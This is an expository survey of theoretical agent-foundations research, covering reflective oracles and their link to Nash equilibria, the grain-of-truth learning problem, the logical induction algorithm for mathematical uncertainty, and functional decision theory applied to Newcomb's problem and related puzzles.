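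The hardest case is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose M queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. If q is less than 1/2, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which makes q equal to 1, a contradiction.
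2. If q is greater than 1/2, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which makes q equal to 0, another contradiction.
3. If q is exactly 1/2, M outputs 1 exactly half the time. In this case the oracle may randomise, so a fifty-fifty answer is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by a fair coin toss. Other programs can still use the oracle to estimate M's output probability, because it always answers yes for 0.49 and no for 0.51. By narrowing the range this way, a program can find another's output probability to any precision without running it, so the two don't simulate each other forever.

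### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and her co-authors had to show that all the answers can be consistent at once for infinitely many programs that refer to one another. They started from an arbitrary assignment, which gives every question a probability of yes and every program a probability of outputting 1. They then defined which revised assignments are acceptable. If a program's assigned probability is above p, the revised answer to the question about p must be yes. If it is below p, the answer must be no, and if it equals p, any probability of yes is acceptable. A program's revised probability comes from its next step. If that step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, the revised probability is a weighted average over the possible results.

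A reflective oracle corresponds to a fixed point, an assignment that is among its own acceptable revisions. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that one exists.

The contrary program shows why the freedom to randomise matters. For any q below 1/2, the only acceptable revision is 1, and for any q above 1/2 it is 0. If the rule jumped straight from 1 to 0, no value would map to itself. Because every value from 0 to 1 is acceptable at q = 1/2, a vertical line joins the two parts of the rule's graph, and q = 1/2 is a fixed point.

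John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria, and his result is closely connected to the existence of reflective oracles. Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, where u(a) is the utility of action a. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if not. When both actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is fine.

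Fallenstein and colleagues proved that when several of these agents share an environment, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Classical game theory needs a list of the players and assumes they can randomise. In this model, each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment, and equilibrium follows from each agent maximising its own expected utility.

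The agents use causal reasoning, so two identical copies would still both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Reflective oracles let an agent predict its copy, but they don't settle whether the agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what the copy will do.

### Learning to play against equals

The 2015 equilibrium theorem is about agents that already know their environment. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein studied agents that have to learn about theirs in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Jan Leike was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein were at MIRI.

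The hypotheses were all environments that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. A stronger version of the oracle's definition handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The definition requires the oracle to answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5, and leaves it free in between. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every program gives probabilities that add up to 1. A program with the oracle can then compute a weighted average of all the hypotheses and a best response to that average. The Bayesian agent is therefore among the things it can reason about, and so are other agents like it.

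This does not guarantee that the agents learn to play well. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know what game it is in may start out almost certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever. Leike and colleagues constructed such a case for Matching Pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads. They win two thirds and one third of the rounds. Each could do better by changing its play, but neither thinks the risk is worth taking, so they never approach an equilibrium even though they have a grain of truth.

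Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to correct a bad starting belief. Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game where all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response tends to 1.

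The theorem is an asymptotic guarantee, so it describes the limit of unlimited time and sets no bound on errors before then. The agents also learn nothing reliable about situations that never come up. The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage* says that the work shows the problem is not inherently unsolvable, but that Thompson sampling has to sacrifice many planning periods before it converges.

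Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested no such solution existed. John Nachbar's result assumes, roughly, that for every randomising strategy in the class there is a deterministic one whose moves it could always happen to match. The oracle class breaks this assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, uses the oracle to find the t-th program's more likely move and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list therefore eventually differs from it.

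Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs, players almost never find two actions exactly equal in value, so they never randomise. This argument does not apply to agents with a reflective oracle, because the oracle affects their beliefs through its treatment of programs that never finish, and can make the two values exactly equal. That answers the objection mathematically, but the solution then depends on the oracle to produce very precise coincidences.

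### What "limit-computable" means

The 2015 proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find one. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of estimates of each answer that converges to the correct probability. Anyone can stop the program and use its latest estimate, but in general nobody knows how close that estimate is.

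Their program works in stages. At stage k it proposes answers to the first k questions, rounding each probability to a multiple of 1/2^k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the proposed answers conflict with the results. If they don't, it moves to the next stage. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program returns to it only finitely many times and its answers eventually stop changing.

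Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that comes within a small margin of the best reward is. No program can compute a complete reflective oracle exactly, but Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to construct, for some finite lists of questions, an ordinary game whose equilibria give consistent answers. Any method for finding equilibria can therefore compute that part of the oracle.

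### Corrections and extensions

MIRI's July 2016 newsletter described the paper as "the first general reduction of game-theoretic reasoning to expected utility maximization". The claim went somewhat further than the proofs. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues wrote in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier work "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2025 paper's four authors include Leike and Taylor, so it is partly a correction of their own work.

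The 2016 paper focused on Thompson sampling in unknown games. It said that convergence for ordinary Bayesian players in a known, repeated game followed immediately, but it did not construct the necessary set of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues constructed the set and proved the result. The 2016 paper had also said that players must know their opponents are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary.

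They also applied the oracle to Self-AIXI, a 2023 design that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The original argument that Self-AIXI learns to act well relied on its policy being among the policies it considered, but gave no set of policies for which this was true, and reflective oracles provide such a set. The argument also depends on a technical condition about actions the agent does not normally take, which nobody has shown to hold for any set of policies and environments.

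*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, 2025) took self-prediction further. It described agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses expects others to resemble it. It can then treat its own choice as evidence about theirs. Two copies that reason this way can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the causal agents of 2015.

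Meulemans and colleagues disliked that a reflective oracle has freedom in how it assigns the missing probability of programs that never finish, although they noted that predictions still converge in computable environments. They proposed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which leaves the missing probability out. Programs can query it for the predictions of a single weighted mixture of all programs, including those that query the inductor themselves. Its drawbacks are that all agents must start with the same prior beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

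The paper is the clearest sign that the idea spread beyond MIRI's circle. One of its authors wrote in a forum thread, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, that the team came from multi-agent learning research and turned to AIXI and reflective oracles because it was hard to formulate a coherent theory without them. Meulemans and colleagues also suggest their agents as a theoretical model of current AI systems that predict both actions and observations. But the theorems concern idealised agents, and no trained network uses an oracle of either kind.

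### Which oracle would the agents share?

Every result about several agents assumes that they use the same oracle, but many reflective oracles exist. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must swerve left or right. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. By the 2015 theorem, one reflective oracle makes both drivers go left and another makes both go right. If each driver consulted a different one, they could crash even though each correctly followed its own oracle. Game theorists have long asked how players settle on one equilibrium, and the same problem arises here in explaining how agents come to share an oracle.

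Wyeth and colleagues called the assumption that agents share an oracle critical and found it hard to justify. The assumption makes more sense for a single agent that uses the same oracle to model both itself and its environment. They also suggested, more speculatively, that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might share an oracle. It is still unknown how special reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem, and some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

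In 2018, Nate Soares listed reflective oracles among the conceptual progress to which MIRI had contributed. They belong there as deconfusion, because it had seemed that equally powerful ideal reasoners could not consistently predict one another, and now there is an exact model in which they do. The case for their engineering value is much weaker. Leike and colleagues called their solution "purely theoretical", though they hoped that the limit-computable construction would lead to practical methods. An engineer who ran it would not know how long to wait for a correct answer or how wrong the current answer might be. Real systems have to predict one another before they have finished calculating, so they need a theory of how good their unfinished guesses are.

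## Logical induction: probabilities for mathematical claims

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this answer, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the claim contradicts arithmetic and its probability has to be 0. The only permitted answers are therefore 0 and 1, and the reasoner has to compute the digit to find out which is correct. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

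*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that the obvious repair, applying the law only to implications that somebody has already proved, leaves open the original question of what probability to give a claim before the proof arrives. The paper, by five researchers at MIRI, proposes what it calls a partial solution.

The researchers had earlier written that a good method should detect two kinds of patterns. The first is patterns in what is provable, such as the fact that a program cannot output both 3 and 4 on the same input. The second is statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. According to MIRI's announcement of the paper, simple algorithms could detect either kind, but the two types of algorithm seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant found logical induction while trying to do both at once.

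### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors imagine a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must buy or sell shares, so a probability of 30 per cent means a price of 30 cents. The reasoner can change its prices every day, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems. In the paper's standard example, by day n this process has published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

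The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader produces an order to buy and sell shares, and the order may depend on all the prices so far. The trader must do this in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

Most sentences are still undecided on any given day, so a trader's combined cash and shares are valued under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that satisfies it is called a logical inductor.

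Suppose shares in a claim and in its negation each cost $0.45. A trader can buy one of each for $0.90. Exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.10, even if nobody ever finds out which it is. If the prices stay the same, the trader can do this every day, and its profit grows without limit at no risk. The criterion therefore rules out prices that stay this way forever, but it allows prices that are wrong for a day or a year, because the profit from those is finite.

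Suppose a program can quickly generate an endless sequence of provable sentences with long proofs, and each sentence is priced at $0.60 until its proof appears. A trader buys one share, waits for the proof, gains $0.40, and repeats this with a later sentence. Because it holds only one unproved share at a time, it never risks more than $0.60 of its own money, but its gains grow without limit. The argument works for any price that stays below $1 by a fixed margin. The trader buys each share before the proof appears, so the prices must approach $1 before then too.

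The idea comes from an older defence of probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that people whose probabilities break its laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses them money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can construct such bets. Only someone who knew every consequence of their beliefs would be safe. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, hence the title of a shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). The logical induction criterion relaxes the standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing power and ruling out only unlimited profits.

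### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an ordinary computer program can produce prices that satisfy the criterion, given enough time. This isn't obvious, since there are infinitely many traders and they can all react to the prices. The program works in four steps.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all polynomial-time trading programs in a fixed order. On day n it considers only the first n of them.
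2. **Cap their budgets.** Some traders are reckless and could lose any amount. The algorithm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that might lose more than the copy's budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so a copy with a large enough budget can trade exactly as the original would.
3. **Pool them.** The algorithm adds the copies' orders together and gives later copies less and less weight, so that the pool's possible losses stay finite. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the pool would make unlimited profits too, since even a tiny fraction of an unlimited amount is unlimited. It is therefore enough to stop the pool.
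4. **Find prices that leave the pool nothing to gain.** Suppose the pool's order for some sentence is 7 − 10p shares when the price is p dollars. It buys below $0.70, sells above $0.70, and does nothing at exactly $0.70, so the algorithm sets the price there.

With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm needs prices that work for all of them together. One way to adjust the prices is to raise each one where the pool wants to buy and lower it where the pool wants to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the pool either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the pool gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on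 day n. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so the pool cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader in it.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if orders change gradually as prices change, which the definition of a trader requires. This requirement also deals with sentences that refer to their own price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true and traders should buy, while at 60 cents it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no stable price, but there is one if its order shrinks gradually to zero and then turns into a sale. Reflective oracles avoid the same kind of paradox by answering at random. A logical inductor's prices for an endless list of these sentences, one for each day, get extremely close to 50 cents. Some are slightly above and some slightly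 below, and no polynomial-time method can tell which.

### What the theorems promise

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a method for reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and nobody can efficiently exploit it. They proved that ten others follow. This result is their main evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to guess well about mathematics. Most of the proofs show that if the property failed, some trader could make unlimited profits.

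The simplest theorem is that the price of every sentence eventually converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high, which the logical induction criterion rules out. But the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes, and a price that has been steady for a long time may still move.

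The settled prices also obey all the laws of probability, a property called coherence in the limit. Every theorem ends up at 1 and every contradiction at 0. But a program could get every theorem right in the end without ever making a useful guess, by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm in 2012 that was coherent in the limit. The advance in 2016 was an algorithm that also made good guesses before a proof was found.

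The main theorem about such guesses, provability induction, generalises the example of the family priced at $0.60. If a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input, one can prove it by running the program to the end. For large enough n, a logical inductor will give a probability near 1 to "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the run would take until day 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

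The theorem doesn't bound how large n has to be before the guesses are good. It also applies only to families of sentences, so it gives no guarantee for any single conjecture.

Relations between claims are often predictable even when the truth of each claim is not. In the same example, a logical inductor may be unable to predict which of the three outputs will appear, but its probabilities for them will eventually sum to about 1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, its probabilities for each group will eventually sum to about 3. The individual probabilities can still rise and fall as it discovers more.

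The theorem on pseudorandom sequences answers the puzzle about π. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the digits directly is infeasible. Suppose no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out positions where 7 turns up more or less often than one time in ten. Then the probability that the algorithm assigns on day n to the n-th of these digits being a 7 approaches 10 per cent as n grows. The theorem needs that assumption because mathematicians have not proved that the digits of π are unpredictable in this way. The result is again about the long run, so it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm gives 10 per cent for the 87,653rd digit on any particular day.

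Calibration means that of the claims given a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent turn out to be true. Logical inductors achieve this in the long run if the proportion of true claims settles down, which it may not. Suppose a list of sentences comes in blocks, each ten times as long as the last, and the sentences in a block are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit. The right probability for each sentence is 50 per cent. But when each block ends, it contains about nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the proportion of true ones keeps swinging between roughly 90 per cent or more and 10 per cent or less. Even a perfect reasoner's record would usually look badly calibrated. In such cases the calibration theorem guarantees only that the record comes arbitrarily close to looking right again and again.

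### Trust without proof

The theorems about self-reference matter most for the rest of MIRI's programme. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies on proof from trusting its own proofs in general, but a logical inductor can trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, if we condition on the inductor giving φ a high probability later, its probability for φ is high, even if its current probability for φ is low. The exceptions are paradoxical sentences. An example is the sentence φ defined as "in the future I will give φ a probability below 50 per cent", where "I" is the inductor. If the future probability is at least 50 per cent, φ is false, so the inductor correctly gives φ a very low probability on that assumption.

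This trust is narrower than an agent that builds a successor would need. It covers only the future output of the same calculation, not the output of a different program or of the same program after someone has tampered with it.

For any increasing function f that a computer can calculate, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic also becomes nearly certain on day n, as n grows, that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer from those axioms leads to a contradiction. Another theorem in the paper shows that the limiting probability is below 1 for any sentence that cannot be proved and above 0 for any sentence that cannot be disproved. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the inductor never becomes certain that the axioms are free of contradiction.

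The trader behind that result spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls to 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price fell all the way to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 if the sentence were true. Nobody can disprove the sentence, so nobody can rule out that payoff. The price therefore has to stop falling somewhere above zero.

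People generally become more confident in "every x has this property" as they see more examples, and the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an ideal reasoner who had seen all the examples should be certain. A logical inductor's caution keeps it from meeting this standard. In the example of the slow program, it becomes nearly certain about each output in turn, but never fully certain that the pattern holds for all inputs. No computable method could meet Gaifman's standard without giving up coherence in the limit.

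If someone sets all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 to zero, the altered sequence is still a logical inductor. The same is true if they ruin the probabilities for the first million days. The criterion only constrains the probabilities in the long run, so it doesn't limit how bad they can be on any particular day.

### A first theory of mathematical guessing

MIRI presented logical induction as a counterpart to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which handles uncertainty about observations but not about mathematics. From the start, MIRI described the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Stuff That's Happened* that the logical induction paper directly addressed a question readers of his blog had raised repeatedly.

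Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that logical inductors give at least a clue about why people say "probably" when they talk about mathematics. He called this "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works, but "an interesting hint", and thought it was relevant to how real AI systems could reason, because they might also use probabilities in mathematics. In the same update, Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that before releasing the result, MIRI had worried that it might be dangerous, although it contained "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all". She added that MIRI's efforts would look mostly inane to her if she didn't have the concept of deconfusion.

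Logical induction removed a confusion. Before 2016, researchers had a list of desired properties, some of which contradicted one another, and no example of a computable method that satisfied most of them. Logical induction is such an example, and anyone can check the proofs. The seventeen properties also look less miscellaneous now, because a single rule accounts for many of them.

### Why nobody can use the algorithm

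Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its running time is enormous. To enforce the traders' budgets, it has to check what each trader could lose under every way of labelling the sentences true or false that is still possible. A hundred independent sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, which is more than 10³⁰. It then has to search for prices by trial and error.

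It would also learn slowly, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each trader on the list starts with half as much money as the one before, so the hundredth starts with 1/2¹⁰⁰ dollars. If that trader has spotted the provable family priced at $0.60 and always bets everything it has, each proof multiplies its money by about 1.67. It needs about 136 proofs in a row before it has even one dollar to influence prices with. If each proof takes twice as long as the one before, that will never happen in practice. A trader that understood something as complicated as number theory would probably be much further down the list.

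The guarantees are therefore asymptotic, and where the proofs imply a rate of convergence, it is poor. Someone who ran a logical inductor for a year could not tell from the theorems how far to trust its answers. The researchers noted that one could give the traders less computing time, which would make the algorithm faster but able to detect fewer patterns.

MIRI hoped that logical induction would have indirect benefits. Solomonoff's predictor cannot be run, but MIRI credited it with inspiring practical methods that combine many predictors, and suggested that logical induction might inspire similar methods for mathematical uncertainty. MIRI also hoped it would help machines learn what people want by watching them. If a person makes a losing move in chess, the machine should not conclude that the person wanted to lose. It needs a model of someone who knows the rules but has not worked out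 all their consequences, and a logical inductor is an idealised model of such a reasoner.

### Radical probabilism

In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski tried to explain what the result meant for reasoning in general. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had developed a very similar view decades earlier without any interest in mathematical uncertainty.

The prices in a logical inductor can change through further calculation alone, without any new observation. On the standard view this is irrational, because a rational person changes their probabilities only after observing something, and then by Bayes' rule. A Dutch-book argument seems to support the standard view, since a bookmaker can make money from anyone who plans to update in any other way. But Demski pointed out that the bookmaker has to know in advance how the person will update. Someone still thinking about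 a hard problem doesn't know where the thinking will lead, and neither does a bookmaker with no better information, so that person can rationally change their mind without observing anything.

Beliefs must still settle down eventually, they should be calibrated, and nobody should be able to predict today which way their own probability will move tomorrow. Reasoners who follow Bayes' rule don't automatically meet the first two constraints. Suppose a coin is fair, but somebody considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the next toss moves the probability of one hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3, and later tosses bring it back. This happens infinitely often, so the person's beliefs never settle. Bayesian guarantees of convergence usually require the truth to be among the hypotheses, which is the grain of truth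 assumption again, but logical induction doesn't need that assumption.

Demski also gave a practical example, in which two experts examine an object that may be of human or alien origin. A metallurgist's tests favour a human origin by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's judgement favours an alien origin by 2 to 1. If these opinions are independent, together they favour a human origin by 2 to 1. Someone who started at 3 to 1 for a human origin should then move to 6 to 1, and doesn't need to know exactly what either expert saw. This advice is useful, but it comes from Jeffrey and from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks, which did not rely on logical induction.

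Demski would have expected a successful project to produce new practical tools: a revised information theory, a way to describe how the relation between two quantities changes as one thinks about them for longer, and some counterpart to Bayesian networks. He wrote that he still had none of these to offer. In MIRI's (2020) review of the year's research, he said that one could read the essay as merely an explanation of the older result, but that he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective.

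Other follow-up work has also been theoretical. Within weeks of the paper, MIRI (2016) listed four forum posts. One showed that the set of logical inductors is not convex, so averaging the prices of two logical inductors does not always produce another. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a different framework, for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. MIRI considered it some of its most interesting public work of 2020 and thought it might also help to combine probability with logic. Forum posts still refer to Demski's essay, including *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* and *Legitimate Deliberation*, both from 2025. The most direct attempt to build on the 2016 theorems is the work on tiling by Demski and colleagues.

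### No advice on decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but makes no decisions, including about what to think about. A person with an urgent decision concentrates on the few questions that bear on it and stops when the answer is clear enough, whereas the algorithm works through its list of traders in the same order regardless of what anyone needs to know. Garrabrant and colleagues counted this among its clear drawbacks.

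Logical induction also doesn't settle how an agent should compare its options. To do that, the agent needs logical counterfactuals, and the natural way to get them from a logical inductor is to use conditional probabilities. The probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. But if ψ says that a deterministic agent takes an action it will not take, ψ is false, and its price goes to zero once the deductive process refutes it. When the price is exactly zero, the paper's definition sets the conditional probability of every sentence to 1, including both "the agent becomes rich" and "the agent is ruined".

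## Functional decision theory: choosing when others can predict the choice

An agent that can estimate probabilities still needs a rule for choosing between its options. Philosophers mostly argue about two. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome, counting everything the action is evidence for. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it does the same but holds fixed whatever lies outside its control. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) draws the contrast this way and adds that EDT, so described, is not obviously irrational.

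The rules usually agree. They come apart when an action goes together with something it doesn't cause, for example because somebody has predicted it.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. She can no longer change what is in the boxes.

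An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, so it takes one box. If it takes one box, the million is there with 99 per cent probability, and one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. If it takes both, the million is there with 1 per cent probability, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

A causal agent reasons that its choice cannot affect what is already in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The agent therefore takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent leaves with $1,000.

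EDT seems to do better here, but it does badly in other cases. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a homeowner who hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who never errs finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse. An evidential homeowner pays, because once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound. A causal homeowner refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Anyone who knows how the evidential homeowner reasons can get money out of her with well-chosen good news.

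MIRI wanted a single rule that takes one box and also refuses to pay for the letter.

### Choosing the output of a function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output with the best consequences. Functional decision theory (FDT) counts all the consequences of that output, including those that come through the agent's own action, the actions of its copies, and any prediction based on an accurate model of the function.

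Yudkowsky and Soares gave the example of two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and somebody enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both display 7336. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the same sum, a link Yudkowsky and Soares called subjunctive dependence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other. An FDT agent takes subjunctive dependence into account when it imagines choosing differently, and ignores mere correlations.

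Under each of the three rules, an agent maximises an expected value, written E. V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a diagram of what depends on what.

| Theory | Choose the action a that maximises | What changes when the agent imagines choosing a |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(V ∣ Obs = x, Act = a) | Everything correlated with the action |
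| CDT | E(V ∣ do(Act = a), Obs = x) | Only what the action causes |
| FDT | E(V ∣ do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) | Everything that depends on the function's output |

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate do(Act = a), the agent sets the action to a in its diagram, then follows the arrows outward and recalculates only what they reach. An FDT agent does the same thing one step further back, setting the output of its decision function instead of the action. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from that output to both the action and the prediction, so the FDT agent calculates an expected $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box. In the termite case, no arrow runs from the output to the termites, so it refuses to pay.

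The formulas also differ in how they treat the observation x. Evidential and causal agents use x to rule out possibilities, whereas an FDT agent uses it only to identify the input for which it is choosing the function's output. An FDT agent therefore still cares about situations that x rules out.

This matters in a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

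Once in the city, a causal or evidential hitchhiker compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and keeps the money. She can foresee this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves her there. An FDT hitchhiker pays even though she is already safe in the city, because she asks which output of her decision function gives the smaller average loss. If it outputs "pay", she has a 99 per cent chance of getting the ride and losing $1,000, and a 1 per cent chance of dying, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it outputs "refuse", the driver abandons her with 99 per cent probability, for an average loss of $990,000.

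The same reasoning determines when an FDT agent should resist blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage. Carrying out the threat would also hurt him, so he makes it only if he predicts that his victim will pay. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. At that error rate, an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, but it would pay if the rate were above 0.1 per cent.

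### Earlier versions of the idea

FDT grew out of two theories that MIRI's researchers and their correspondents had discussed online. Wei Dai described updateless decision theory (UDT) in a forum post in 2009, and Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory in 2010.

Yudkowsky was answering an old argument that nobody could consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the "smoking lesion" case, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. In both cases, a background condition settles the large prize before the agent decides whether to take a small sure gain. Yudkowsky imagined offering a causal agent a binding commitment in each case. It would commit to taking one box before the predictor made up her mind, since this would cause her to fill the box. It would decline to commit to giving up smoking, since this would not affect its chance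 of cancer. Even a causal agent therefore recognises that the cases differ, because the predictor models the agent's choice and the lesion doesn't.

An updateless agent, like those in the later tiling theorems, does what it would have committed to in advance. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, such an agent acts as all of its copies at once until it learns which one it is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows the advantage with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars.

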